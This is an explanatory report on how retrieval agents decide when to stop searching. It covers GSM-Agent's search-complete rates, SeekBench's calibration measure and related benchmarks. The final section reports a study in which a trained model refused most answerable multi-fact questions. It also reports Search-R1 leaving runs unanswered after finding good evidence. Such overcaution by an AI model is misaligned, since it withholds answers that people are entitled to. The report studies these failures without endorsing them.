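# Premature answering and search completeness in language-model agents that answer from retrieved documents

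## How a retrieval agent searches and when it answers

A retrieval agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that answers questions by searching a collection of documents. It calls a search tool, reads the results, and then either searches again or answers. The number of searches usually isn't fixed in advance. The agent may run one search or fifty, and in most systems it decides when it has enough information to answer.

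An agent that stops searching before it has all the evidence the question needs gives a premature answer. One that stops too late over-searches, spending time and money on results that add nothing. Search completeness is how much of the needed evidence the agent had found when it stopped. The answer alone does not show this, so researchers study the trajectory, which is the full record of a run's reasoning, searches, results and final answer.

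### The search loop

Many retrieval agents follow a pattern that Yao, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *ReAct* (2022). The model cycles through a thought, an action and an observation, which is whatever the action returns. For question answering, the available actions were searching for a Wikipedia page, looking up the next sentence containing a given phrase on that page, and finishing with an answer. A thought only adds text that later steps can build on and has no effect outside the model.

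An invented question shows how this goes. Suppose the town of Ellerby has three footbridges, and someone asks an agent which is the longest. Three documents in the collection matter, one for each bridge. Mill Bridge is 157 feet long (about 48 metres), Station Bridge is 61 metres and Weir Bridge is 35 metres. A run might begin like this:

1. The agent reads the question and reasons about what it lacks, namely three lengths.
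2. It writes a query, say "Ellerby footbridge length".
3. The search tool ranks the documents in the collection against the query and returns the top few. Older tools rank by shared words. Newer ones turn the query and the documents into lists of numbers and rank by how close those lists are.
4. The agent reads the results. The Mill Bridge record comes third, and the other four results concern a bridge in a different town.
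5. The agent reasons again. It can write a new query, ask for the next page of results, open a document in full if it has a tool for that, or give a final answer.

Each call to the search tool, including a request for the next page, is one search round. How much an agent sees per round depends on the set-up. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of hard research questions, returns five documents per query in its standard set-up and shows only the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each. *GSM-Agent* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also returns five at a time but lets the agent turn the page up to 19 times, so one query can reach 100 documents.

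Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, write the loop down formally. At step *t* the agent has a history *h*ₜ, made up of the question and all earlier reasoning, actions and observations. From that history it produces a piece of reasoning τₜ and an action *a*ₜ:

(τₜ, *a*ₜ) ~ π(· | *h*ₜ)

Here π is the agent's policy, which assigns probabilities to its possible next actions. Each action is either a tool call, such as a search, or a final answer, which ends the process. After a tool call, the agent adds the result to the history and chooses its next action.

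Commercial software works the same way. In Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the loop runs until Claude, the company's model, produces a response with no tool calls. In OpenAI's *Running agents*, tool calls likewise continue the loop, and a final answer with no further tool work ends it. The agent can therefore end its search by writing an answer without requesting another search, and it doesn't have to declare that its evidence is complete.

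The agent's instructions usually don't add a check either. The agent prompt in *RECAP* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, contains the line "When you have found the answer, call the *finish* tool", which leaves the agent to judge whether it has found the answer.

Some systems add a check before the agent finishes. In *Harness-Search* (2026), a system of several cooperating models, a separate auditor must approve any request to end the search. The auditor tries to write an answer from the evidence so far and checks whether that evidence is complete and supports the answer. It then either accepts the request or sends the search back with a note of what is missing. *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (2026) describes a check in every round, before the next query, but the same model that manages the evidence also does the checking.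 Anthropic lets developers attach their own test at the point where the agent finishes.

### One question, four endings

The Ellerby run can end in four ways.

The agent may find all three lengths, compare them correctly and answer Station Bridge. That is the complete and right ending.

An agent asked for the longest bridge in Ellerby may find Mill Bridge and Station Bridge, never find Weir Bridge, and answer Station Bridge anyway. The answer is right, but the agent guessed that Weir Bridge was shorter. The agent might also answer correctly from memory, without searching at all, if the model's training text included a local news story about "Station Bridge, the longest in Ellerby".

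The agent may find only the documents on Mill Bridge and Weir Bridge and answer Mill Bridge, which is wrong even though it is the best answer those two documents support.

The agent may also find all three and still answer incorrectly. Mill Bridge's length is in feet, and an agent that overlooks the unit will compare 157 with 61 and pick Mill Bridge.

| Ending | Documents found | Answer | Score for accuracy | Premature? |
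|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and right | 3 of 3 | Station Bridge | 1 | No |
| Incomplete and right | 2 of 3 | Station Bridge | 1 | Yes |
| Incomplete and wrong | 2 of 3 | Mill Bridge | 0 | Yes |
| Complete and wrong | 3 of 3 | Mill Bridge | 0 | No |

Accuracy is the share of questions an agent gets right, so it does not distinguish between the top two rows or between the bottom two. The last column groups the rows differently, so a reader cannot infer its values from accuracy.

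The effect can be large. Suppose an agent answers many questions of this kind and always stops after finding two of the three bridges. If the bridge it misses is random, the two it has seen include the longest one two-thirds of the time, and it then picks correctly. The agent therefore scores about 67% without completing any of its searches.

More generally, let *s* be the search-complete rate, the share of tasks in which the agent retrieved every document it needed. Let *r*₁ be its accuracy on those tasks and *r*₀ its accuracy on the rest. Then

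accuracy = *s* · *r*₁ + (1 − *s*) · *r*₀

A reported accuracy of 60% gives the left-hand side of the equation but leaves the three terms on the right unknown. The score could come from an agent that completes 60% of its searches and answers correctly in exactly those cases, or from one that completes every search but misreads the evidence 40% of the time. More searching might help the first agent but would not help the second. Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) object to scoring only the answers for similar reasons in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, and built SeekBench, a benchmark that examines the steps of a run.

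### Gold documents, recall and the two errors

Gold documents are the documents that a benchmark's makers marked as containing the needed evidence. For the Ellerby question there are three. Evidence recall is the share of them that the agent has retrieved so far. If *G* is the set of gold documents and *R*ₜ is everything the agent has retrieved up to round *t*, then

evidence recall at round *t* = |*R*ₜ ∩ *G*| / |*G*|

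Recall starts at 0, can only rise, and reaches 1 when the search is complete. The Ellerby agent has a recall of one third after its first query. Recall covers all the queries in a run, so an agent that writes several mediocre ones can still end with full recall.

Chen and colleagues use "gold" more narrowly than this report does. They reserve it for documents that contain the final answer, which average 2.9 per question. They call the wider set that supports every clue "evidence documents", which average 6.1 per question, and this set matches "gold documents" as defined here. An agent can find a page containing the final answer and still lack the pages that show that the answer is right.

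A premature answer is a final answer that the agent chooses to give before it has retrieved all the evidence it needs. The definition does not depend on whether the answer is correct or whether further searching would have succeeded. If the Weir Bridge record were worded so oddly that no sensible query would find it, an agent that gave up on it and answered after forty rounds would still have answered prematurely. A long search can therefore be incomplete. The term describes the state of the evidence and does not imply that the agent was careless.

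Over-searching means continuing to search after the evidence is sufficient. The Ellerby agent over-searches if it has all three lengths and runs six more queries about footbridges. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) defines it more broadly, counting any search that fails to improve the response as unnecessary. This includes searches for facts the model already knew and fruitless searches made while evidence was still missing. The narrower definition excludes those fruitless searches, since an agent with two of the three lengths has good reason to keep trying.

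### Not retrieved, not used, not sufficient

People often say that an agent "didn't have the evidence" and mean quite different things by it.

The clearest case is a gold document that never appeared in any search result. Comparing the identifiers of the retrieved documents with a list of gold documents detects this without any need for judgment.

In other cases the search returns the right document, but the agent doesn't open it or doesn't use it. This happens easily when previews are short. Documents in BrowseComp-Plus average more than 5,000 words, so a 512-token preview shows less than a tenth of a typical one. If the length of Station Bridge is on page nine of a council report, the agent can retrieve the report, read the preview and move on without seeing the figure. Evidence recall still counts that document as found, because it measures what the search tool returned, which can be much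 more than what the agent read. Searching more would not fix this, since the agent needs to open the report it has already found.

Liu and colleagues distinguish these cases by calling a wrong answer a "retrieval gap" if the agent retrieved none of the gold documents (in the narrower sense of "gold") and a "utilization gap" if it retrieved at least one. A run that found only one of two gold documents therefore counts as a utilization gap, even though a document was missing. They put such runs in a "boundary" subgroup so that readers can exclude them.

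For questions with no gold list, judging whether the evidence was sufficient requires reading what the agent retrieved. Liu and colleagues use a second language model for this when they test agents on the open web. It breaks the question into the facts required, marks which searches found a new one, and judges whether the collected facts are enough together.

Judging whether the evidence is sufficient can give a different result from counting how many listed documents the agent found. If the Ellerby collection had also contained an unlisted tourist leaflet with all three lengths, an agent that found only the leaflet would have had sufficient evidence but an evidence recall of zero. The judgment can also be wrong, since a judge who doesn't know that a later survey corrected one of the lengths may well call the evidence sufficient when it isn't.

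### Stopping by choice and running out of budget

An agent can also be forced to stop. Liu and colleagues cap each run at 128 turns and 150 minutes. A run can also end because a tool fails or because the accumulated history no longer fits in the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

A run that hits a limit before the agent answers is incomplete, but it contains no premature answer because the agent never chose to answer. Agent software usually records the difference. Anthropic has separate result codes for finishing normally, reaching the turn limit and reaching the spending limit, and OpenAI lists exceeding the turn limit as a failure. Anthropic's code for a normal finish is "success", which can mislead because a run can finish normally with incomplete evidence or a wrong answer. Research papers vary in how they treat runs that hit a limit. Liu and colleagues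 include runs that produced no answer when they sort failures into their two gaps, so not all of their retrieval gaps are premature answers.

It can be unclear whether an agent chose to answer or was forced to. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) give agents a budget of eight actions and, in some conditions, state that budget in the prompt. An agent that answers on its eighth action has formally chosen to answer, but it may have done so because its budget was running out. They also test a rule under which the harness, the software that runs the loop around the model, removes every option except answering. If evidence is still missing when that happens, the agent did not choose to answer at that point.

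Zhang and colleagues point out that agents with equal scores can stop searching for different reasons. One agent may always stop after the same number of steps, another may wait until its budget is nearly gone, and a third may respond to the evidence. They tell these agents apart by changing the conditions. For example, if the budget doubles and the agent's stopping point moves with it, the agent was basing its decision on the budget.

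### Why the collection has to hold still

To count the documents an agent missed, researchers need to know which documents exist and which are relevant. They know neither on the live web, where pages change or vanish and commercial search engines rank them by unpublished methods. Two runs of the same agent a month apart may therefore get different results, and if the agent never finds a page, researchers cannot be sure the page was available.

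A fixed collection makes searches repeatable. *DeepResearchGym* (2025), for example, provides large stored copies of web pages with its own search interface, so that researchers don't depend on commercial search. Someone still has to mark the relevant documents, which is slow. Chen and colleagues started from 1,266 questions in an earlier benchmark, BrowseComp, which came with answers but no supporting pages. They used OpenAI's o3 model to look for pages that supported each clue. Then 14 students checked the pages, marked the passages that justified each clue, and confirmed that a person could answer the whole question from them. This took over 400 hours and left 830 questions, which share a collection of 100,195 documents, many of them chosen as plausible distractions.

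Even a careful list of relevant documents may leave out one that contains the same facts. The usual scoring treats any unlisted document as irrelevant, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some of these may hold useful evidence. When they do, a count of premature answers based on the list will be somewhat too high. Zhu and colleagues reduce this risk by writing the documents themselves, one for each fact a question requires.

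## Counting missing documents when the full set is known

GSM-Agent, a benchmark that Zhu and colleagues released in September 2025, contains thousands of questions for which the full set of needed documents is known. Zhu and colleagues know the full set because they started with existing problems and wrote the documents from the facts in them.

### Turning school problems into a searchable collection

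The problems come from GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school arithmetic word problems. In one, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the task is to find the total. Zhu and colleagues split each problem into a question and its premises, the separate facts needed to solve it. They turned each premise into a document and put the documents from all the problems into one collection. Natalia's April sales might appear in a chat with her father and her May sales in a diary entry. The agent sees only the question, "How many clips did Natalia sell altogether?" April and May don't appear in it, so the agent has to find out which months count.

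Pooling thousands of problems creates ambiguities. If Alice buys a $5 ice cream in one problem and a $20 book in another, the question of how much Alice spent no longer has one answer. Problems that share a name therefore get different dates, which their questions mention, and a nameless store or bookshelf gets an owner.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did most of this rewriting and checked each document for facts that belonged to another premise. In 30% of the documents, it removed the main character's name from the text so that an agent can't collect every document by searching for the name. The name stays in a label that the agent sees after retrieving the document.

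As a last step, Zhu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet try to solve each problem from that problem's documents, and they dropped the problems it got wrong. That left 7,323 problems and 32,315 documents, or about 4.4 documents per problem, with a range from 1 to 14. The filter shows that the listed documents are enough to solve each problem, but not that every document is necessary.

The search tool ranks documents by embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and shows five per page. An agent has up to 50 rounds in total. Each test used 100 sampled tasks and three random seeds.

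A question with easy arithmetic can still require a difficult search. One question asks how much more Kelly paid than Becky in May 1990. Its six gold documents are about apples, which the question doesn't mention: a purchase log, an order slip, two price labels and two discount records. OpenAI's o3 found Becky's discount record in round 5, then found nothing new for 25 rounds while it searched for ledgers, phone bills, electricity and lunch money. In round 31 it searched for a coupon and found Kelly's discount record and order slip. Those documents showed that the payments were for fruit, and o3 found the other three by round 35. An agent that stopped after 30 rounds would have appeared thorough but found only one of the six documents.

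### Three measures

The search-complete rate counts only the tasks in which an agent retrieved every gold document. An agent that finds five of Kelly and Becky's six documents therefore scores the same on that task as one that finds none.

Extra rounds are the tool calls an agent makes after it has found the last gold document. In the apple run, o3 completed its search in round 35 and made one more query, so it had one extra round. The measure is undefined for tasks with incomplete searches, so the obvious approach is to average over complete tasks alone. The published figures can't be averages over all tasks, because Qwen3-235B, a model from Alibaba, has 1.1 search rounds per task but 4.4 extra rounds. Averaging over complete tasks could explain those two numbers, but not the same model's results under a longer prompt. There Qwen3-235B averages 2.0 rounds per task, completes 36% of its searches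 and has 14.8 extra rounds. Spread over all tasks, the extra rounds alone would come to 5.3 per task, more than the 2.0 reported for all rounds, so the extra-round figures for Qwen3-235B are hard to trust.

Zhu and colleagues treat fewer extra rounds as better, which is debatable because an agent has no list of the documents and can't know when it has found the last one. Gemini 2.5 Pro has only 0.2 extra rounds and o3 has 4.9, yet o3 completes twice as many searches. Some of those extra rounds are probably needed to check for missing documents.

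The premature-total rate is the share of tasks in which an agent "attempted to provide a premature answer before making the final decision". Despite its name, it is not a direct count of premature answers.

### How often the search was complete

The table gives the results under the standard prompt, which tells the agent to find missing facts with the search tools and explains the answer format. The last column is accuracy minus the search-complete rate.

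| Model | Accuracy | Search rounds | Search-complete rate | Premature-total rate | Accuracy minus search-complete rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 68% | 13.3 | 53% | 0% | 15 points |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 10.0 | 52% | 1% | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 7.4 | 42% | 4% | 14 |
| Grok-4 | 53% | 7.2 | 42% | 0% | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 2.9 | 25% | 3% | 13 |
| Kimi K2 | 37% | 5.4 | 24% | 0% | 13 |
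| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25% | 1.9 | 14% | 4% | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 1.9 | 22% | 1% | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20% | 2.1 | 17% | 3% | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19% | 0.9 | 8% | 0% | 11 |
| Qwen3-235B | 19% | 1.1 | 19% | 0% | 0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 13% | 2.1 | 9% | 4% | 4 |

The best agents found every document in only about half of the tasks. With 100 tasks, the standard error of a rate near 50% can be as large as five points, so the order of o3 and GPT-5 is weak evidence of which is better. The gap between them and DeepSeek-V3 is far too large to be due to chance.

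DeepSeek-V3 averaged fewer than one search round per task, and in at least 6% of its runs it didn't search at all. One good query can be enough, since a page of results holds five documents and the median problem has four. But a problem's documents usually cover different subjects. When Zhu and colleagues grouped the collection into clusters of similar documents, each problem's documents fell into 2.9 clusters on average.

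Weak arithmetic explains little of the poor accuracy. GPT-5 scores about 33 points lower as an agent than when its prompt contains the question and all the documents, so its score with everything supplied is close to 100%. Some models, including DeepSeek-V3, lose as much as 80 points. Few of the tasks were impossible, since 88% of them were answered correctly by at least one model.

These rates depend on the prompt as well as the model. A longer prompt with a worked example raised GPT-5's search rounds from 10 to 17, but its search-complete rate fell from 52% to 47% and its accuracy from 67% to 57%. The same prompt nearly doubled Qwen3-235B's search-complete rate, from 19% to 36%.

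### Collection size and search tool

Zhu and colleagues ran two further experiments. The first kept only a quarter or a sixteenth of the problems, along with their documents. The second kept the full collection but replaced the embedding model, which measures how close documents are to a query. The default was OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, and the weakest alternative was a small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. The table shows the search-complete rate in each case.

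| Model | Full collection | A quarter | A sixteenth | Full, weakest embedding model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 53% | 62% | 75% | 39% |
| Grok-4 | 42% | 48% | 66% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | 36% | 56% | 13% |
| Kimi K2 | 24% | 35% | 55% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 27% | 47% | 20% |

Smaller collections contain fewer distracting documents, and every model in the table completed more of its searches in them. Accuracy mostly rose too, for example from 53% to 69% for Grok-4. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy went from 20% to 17% and then 22%, but its share of answers in the required format fell from 97% to about 30%, which may have hidden an improvement.

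The full collection was much harder to search than the smaller ones, but the agents searched only a little more in it. Gemini 2.5 Pro made about three rounds of searches per task in the full collection and two in the smallest, while o3 made 13 and 11. Even in the smallest collection, which had roughly 2,000 documents, o3 missed something in a quarter of its tasks.

The choice of embedding model had little effect on Kimi K2 and GPT-4o but a large effect on o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Zhu and colleagues describe the effect overall as marginal. With the weakest embedding model, o3 lost 14 points of search completeness and 12 points of accuracy, even though it searched for 20 rounds instead of 13. Gemini 2.5 Pro's search-complete rate halved. A low rate can therefore result from a poor search tool as well as from an agent that stops too soon, so agents can only be compared fairly if they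 use the same tool.

### Right answers from incomplete searches

Most of the models answered more tasks correctly than they searched completely. For example, o3 answered 68% of tasks correctly but completed the search on only 53%, so it answered at least 15% of tasks correctly after an incomplete search. The published averages don't give the exact share.

Let *A* be the set of tasks the agent answered correctly and *C* the set in which it found every gold document. The tasks it answered correctly without a complete search are those in *A* but outside *C*. Their share is

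P(*A* and not *C*) = P(*A*) − P(*A* and *C*)

The tasks in both sets can't outnumber the tasks in *C*, so P(*A* and *C*) ≤ P(*C*). Substituting gives

P(*A* and not *C*) ≥ P(*A*) − P(*C*) = accuracy − search-complete rate

o3 answered at least about 15% of all tasks correctly after an incomplete search. Its searches were incomplete on 47% of tasks, so it answered at least about 32% of those tasks correctly (15 out of 47). The same calculation gives at least 31% for GPT-5, 24% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 12% for DeepSeek-V3.

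The minimum is exact only if the agent answers every complete task correctly. If o3 got a tenth of its complete tasks wrong, about 48 points of its correct answers would come from complete searches and the other 21 from incomplete ones. GPT-5's near-perfect score with all the documents in its prompt suggests that the strongest models don't often fail once they have them, although a long search also fills the history with irrelevant text.

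When the difference is close to zero or negative, the bound gives no information. Qwen3-235B may have correctly answered exactly the tasks for which it completed the search, or it may have failed many of those and guessed others correctly. A negative difference does set a minimum for how often a complete search ended in a wrong answer. In the smallest collection, GPT-4o completed 47% of its searches and answered 35% of the tasks correctly, so it found every document but still answered wrongly in at least 12% of the tasks.

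An agent that is missing a fact may still get the right number by inferring the fact. For example, if two friends buy apples at the same stall and each purchase has its own price label, an agent that has found only one label can assume the other price is the same. The agent may also guess, but blind guesses should rarely succeed because GSM-Agent accepts only the exact number.

Models might also answer correctly from memory. GSM8K has been public since 2021, and the instructions for rewriting its problems keep all the original numbers, so a model could have seen the problem about Natalia's clips in training. DeepSeek-R1's results are some evidence against a large effect from memory. It expects a different format for tool calls and made almost no searches, and it answered only 0.3% of the tasks correctly under the standard prompt. This evidence is weak because the prompt also allows "I don't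 know", and other models may remember more.

The list of gold documents may also include some that an agent doesn't need. The instructions for splitting a problem tell the model to turn implicit knowledge into explicit premises. If a problem about weekly wages produced a document stating that a week has seven days, an agent could solve the problem without it. Leaks could also make a gold document unnecessary. A language model checked that no document revealed another document's fact, but if it missed a case, an agent could learn the fact without retrieving the document written for it.

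*Bridge Evidence* (2026), a paper on which documents change the outcome of an agent's search, notes that a document can contain the answer and still make no difference because the agent already knew it. Conversely, a document without the answer can help the agent find it. In one example, the agent needs to know a politician's party. A passage that doesn't mention the party supplies the name Linda Lingle, which the agent uses in its next query to find the party. The paper tests such passages by removing them and checking what happens. The same deletion test on GSM-Agent would show which gold documents agents don't need. Without it, the 15 points for o3 can't be separated into lucky premature answers and searches that missed nothing important.

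### Why the premature-total rate is so low

The premature-total rates in the main table range from 0% to 4%, yet 47% to 92% of tasks ended with at least one gold document missing. Both can be true because the premature-total rate covers attempts made before the final decision.

The standard prompt lets the agent write a provisional answer on a line that starts with four asterisks, or a final answer on a line that starts with four hash signs. An agent that drafts an answer too early and then keeps searching adds to the rate, because it made an attempt before its final decision. An agent that searches once, finds one document out of four and submits its final answer has clearly answered prematurely, but it adds nothing to the rate because it made no earlier attempt.

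One experiment also contradicts the description of the measure as a proportion. Zhu and colleagues used forced continuation, prompting an agent to go on searching each time it tried to stop. The reported values then range from 1.26 for Kimi K2 to 3.44 for Qwen3-235B. No proportion can exceed 1, so in those runs the figure has to be something like the average number of attempts per task. That reading also explains why the values rise, because an ordinary run ends the first time the agent tries to stop, while under forced continuation each failed attempt before the final decision adds to the count.

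Subtracting the search-complete rate from 1 gives a closer estimate of how often agents answer prematurely, but it is only an upper bound because some incomplete runs may not contain a premature answer. The agent may have reached the 50-round limit, ended without a usable answer, or acknowledged the gap by writing "I don't know". It may also have missed a document that it didn't need.

The 50-round limit can explain only a small share of the incomplete searches by agents that search little. Gemini 2.5 Pro left 75% of its searches incomplete but averaged only 2.9 rounds. Fewer than 6% of its runs can have reached the limit, because 6% of runs at 50 rounds would alone bring the average to 3.0. o3 averaged 13.3 rounds, so at most 27% of its runs could have reached the limit. Formatting is a bigger source of uncertainty than the round limit for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, which followed the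 required answer format in only 82% of tasks.

### Ten runs worked through

Ten invented runs show how the measures come apart. Each task has four gold documents.

| Run | Gold documents found | Round of the last gold document | Total rounds | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | Right answer |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | Right answer, after a provisional answer in round 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 | Wrong answer |
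| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | Right answer |
| 5 | 3 | – | 2 | Right answer, with the missing price guessed |
| 6 | 3 | – | 3 | Right answer; the missing document says a week has seven days |
| 7 | 2 | – | 1 | Wrong answer |
| 8 | 1 | – | 4 | Wrong answer |
| 9 | 1 | – | 50 | Round limit reached, no answer |
| 10 | 3 | – | 8 | "I don't know" |

Runs 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 have correct answers, so accuracy is 50%. Runs 1 to 4 are complete, so the search-complete rate is 40%. The average number of search rounds is 88 / 10 = 8.8, although only two runs lasted longer than that and run 9 accounts for more than half of the total. The four complete runs have 0, 2, 4 and 0 extra rounds, an average of 1.5. Dividing by all ten runs would give 0.6.

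Accuracy minus the search-complete rate is 10 points, which is a lower bound on the share of runs that gave a right answer after an incomplete search. The true share is 20%, from runs 5 and 6. The bound is below the true share because the agent in run 3 had retrieved every needed document and still answered wrongly.

One minus the search-complete rate is 60%, but only runs 5, 7 and 8 contain premature answers, so the true rate of premature answering is 30%. In the other three incomplete runs, the agent already knew the fact it hadn't retrieved (run 6), never chose to answer (run 9) or declined to answer (run 10). The premature-total rate is 10%. It excludes all three premature answers and counts only run 2, where the agent drafted an answer too early but kept going and finished with complete evidence.

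Anyone with the trajectories can separate these cases by recording, for each incomplete run, whether the agent answered, whether it had reached a limit, and whether the missing document contained information the agent needed. Checking whether the information was needed takes judgment or a rerun with the document supplied.

### Newer models

The models in the GSM-Agent tables date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Researchers have tested some of the newer models on other collections, where the evidence about missing documents is less direct.

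*Era by Eon* (2026), a benchmark of hidden knowledge in companies, ran twelve agents three times each on eight questions. Claude Fable 5.1 answered correctly in 18 of its 24 runs in one agent program and in 15 of 24 in another. No agent that used Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra correctly answered a question about a signed proposal. Those agents averaged between 7 and 17 tool calls on that question and on one about a roadmap, compared with 17 to 109 on the other six. A short search followed by a wrong answer could mean that an agent stopped too early or that it found a misleading document that seemed to settle the matter, and tool-call counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

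*CMASS* (2026), a suite of search tasks, includes a test that separates finding evidence from using it. The model Sol had answered 34 questions wrongly when it ran its own searches. It answered 32 of those questions correctly when it was given the documents marked as relevant. Nearly all of these failures therefore came from not obtaining the evidence or not picking it out during the search. The test doesn't show how many documents Sol was missing when it first answered.

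Recall was low in *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), where agents look for papers that could inspire new research. An agent's searches missed about half of the gold papers. The first search, which used the query as written, found about two-thirds of the gold papers that did appear, and follow-up searches added few. The agents produce a ranked list of papers, so the finding concerns search completeness and not premature answering.

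GSM-Agent has no separate step for opening a document, so retrieving a document is nearly the same as reading it. The difference is larger when agents have to open pages. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave agents a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. Qwen3.5 gave the hinted answer in ten runs. It had retrieved the gold page in eight of them but opened it in only three. Nemotron gave the hinted answer in 21 runs and hadn't retrieved the gold page in any of them. Counting retrieved documents would mark the page as found in most of these Qwen3.5 runs and missing in all the Nemotron runs, although they all ended with the same kind of error.

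## Judging whether the evidence was sufficient when the agent answered

Most collections have no list of gold documents, so a judge has to decide whether what the agent retrieved was enough. Because a study may cover tens of thousands of trajectories, the judge is usually another language model. Its verdicts depend heavily on what it is instructed to compare the evidence with.

SeekBench, which Shao and colleagues released in 2025 and published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, relies on a judge of this kind.

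### How SeekBench labels a trajectory

Three experts labelled 190 trajectories containing more than 1,800 steps in total. They marked what each piece of reasoning was for, such as planning or working out what was still missing, and whether the retrieved text supported it. They also marked the type of each query, whether each set of results was clear, and whether it was sufficient. Over three rounds, Shao and colleagues cut the scheme from 12 labels to 8 by dropping or merging labels on which the experts often disagreed.

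They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 90% of items and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.8. The experts' κ with one another was 0.811. Language models using the same instructions were also compared with the experts, and κ was 0.754 for GPT-5, 0.731 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.693 for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1-mini then labelled 28,493 further trajectories, about 284,000 steps in all.

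These kappas are averages over several labels, some easier than others. The averages alone can't rule out that a judge is good at telling a plan from a summary but worse at telling whether evidence is sufficient, which is the label that matters for premature answers.

### Evidence state and calibration error

Each turn of a run, meaning one cycle of reasoning, searching and reading, gets two yes-or-no ratings. Clarity *C* is 1 if the results are unambiguous. Quality *Q* is 1 if they contain enough information to address the query. The evidence state is the sum:

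*E* = *C* + *Q*

A score of 0 is poor, 1 is partial and 2 is good. A score of 1 covers both results that are clear but lack the needed fact and results that contain the fact but leave it uncertain which of two people or places it belongs to.

Shao and colleagues then compute how often an agent answers in each state, P(answer | *E* = *k*). A high rate at 0 means that the agent answers on poor evidence, and a low rate at 2 means that it holds back despite good evidence. Their ideal agent answers if and only if the state is 2. The calibration error of one trajectory is its distance from that ideal:

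CE = Σₖ P(*E* = *k*) · |P(answer | *E* = *k*) − π\*(*k*)|

where π\*(*k*) is 1 for *k* = 2 and 0 otherwise. An agent's overall error is the average over its trajectories.

The Ellerby question, about the longest of three footbridges, gives a small example.

| Turn | Query | Results | Evidence state | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Ellerby bridges" | Pages on two towns called Ellerby, no lengths | 0 | Searches |
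| 2 | "Mill Bridge Ellerby length" | A record giving 157 feet | 2 | Searches |
| 3 | "Station Bridge Ellerby length" | A council page giving 61 metres | 2 | Searches |
| 4 | "Ellerby third footbridge" | A clear article about local footpaths, no third bridge | 1 | Answers "Station Bridge" |

The last turn of a SeekBench trajectory has no search of its own, so the example assigns the answer to the turn whose results the agent had just read. The three terms are then:

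- State 0: ¼ × |0 − 0| = 0
- State 1: ¼ × |1 − 0| = 0.25
- State 2: ½ × |0 − 1| = 0.5

The calibration error is 0.75. Multiplied out, the formula gives the share of turns at which the agent did the opposite of the ideal, which here is three out of four (turns 2, 3 and 4).

Calibration error is a weak measure of premature answering. An agent answers at most once per run, so a premature answer adds only one bad turn. Each good turn after which the agent searches again counts just as much, so one bad turn has little effect on the error for a long run.

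### How often agents answered without good results

All the agents tested in SeekBench are based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters. Shao and colleagues tested the base model alone, the same model with a few worked examples in its prompt ("few-shot"), and four agents trained further by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes such as correct answers. The questions came from seven existing question sets.

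A run counts as overconfident if the agent answered when no turn had reached state 2. It counts as overcautious if at least one turn reached state 2 but the agent never gave a final answer.

| Agent | Overconfident | Overcautious | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.1% | 3.0% | 0.329 |
| Few-shot | 51.1% | 2.4% | 0.317 |
| Trained agents together | 35.3% | 8.5% | 0.309 |
| ASearcher | 34.3% | 4.4% | 0.302 |
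| DeepResearcher | 46.1% | 4.8% | 0.309 |
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 4.7% | 0.305 |
| Search-R1 | 22.6% | 18.7% | 0.319 |

Reinforcement learning nearly halved the rate of overconfident answering but barely changed the calibration error. Search-R1 has the lowest overconfident rate of all the agents but the worst calibration error of the trained ones. It answered on only 8.5% of the turns that had good results, compared with 19–21% for ASearcher and DeepResearcher.

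Search-R1 also left 18.7% of its runs unanswered after finding good results, about four times the rate of the other trained agents. Shao and colleagues interpret this as caution, but the category doesn't distinguish runs where the agent declined to answer from runs where it ran out of turns, so some of these runs may not reflect caution.

The overconfident rate mixes two abilities:

overconfident share = P(no good results) × P(answer | no good results)

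An agent can lower this rate by not answering when its results are poor, or by searching better so that fewer runs end without good results. ASearcher reached good evidence faster than the other trained agents, so part of its low rate probably comes from its searches. The fall from 63.1% to 35.3% therefore doesn't show by itself that training taught agents when to stop.

*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) avoids this mixture by taking questions that need several facts and replacing one key fact with an irrelevant one, so there is little doubt that the evidence is insufficient. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model of about the same size, still answered 56.6% of these questions, and it refused only 6.5% of the questions for which it had all the evidence. The paper also shows that training can easily make a model refuse too often. When the training examples with missing evidence were all multi-fact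 questions, the model answered only 3.3% of questions with insufficient evidence, but it also refused 95.6% of the multi-fact questions it had the evidence to answer, apparently because it had learned to refuse that type of question. Training on matched pairs of examples, with and without the key fact, changed these rates to 18.1% and 10.6%, respectively.

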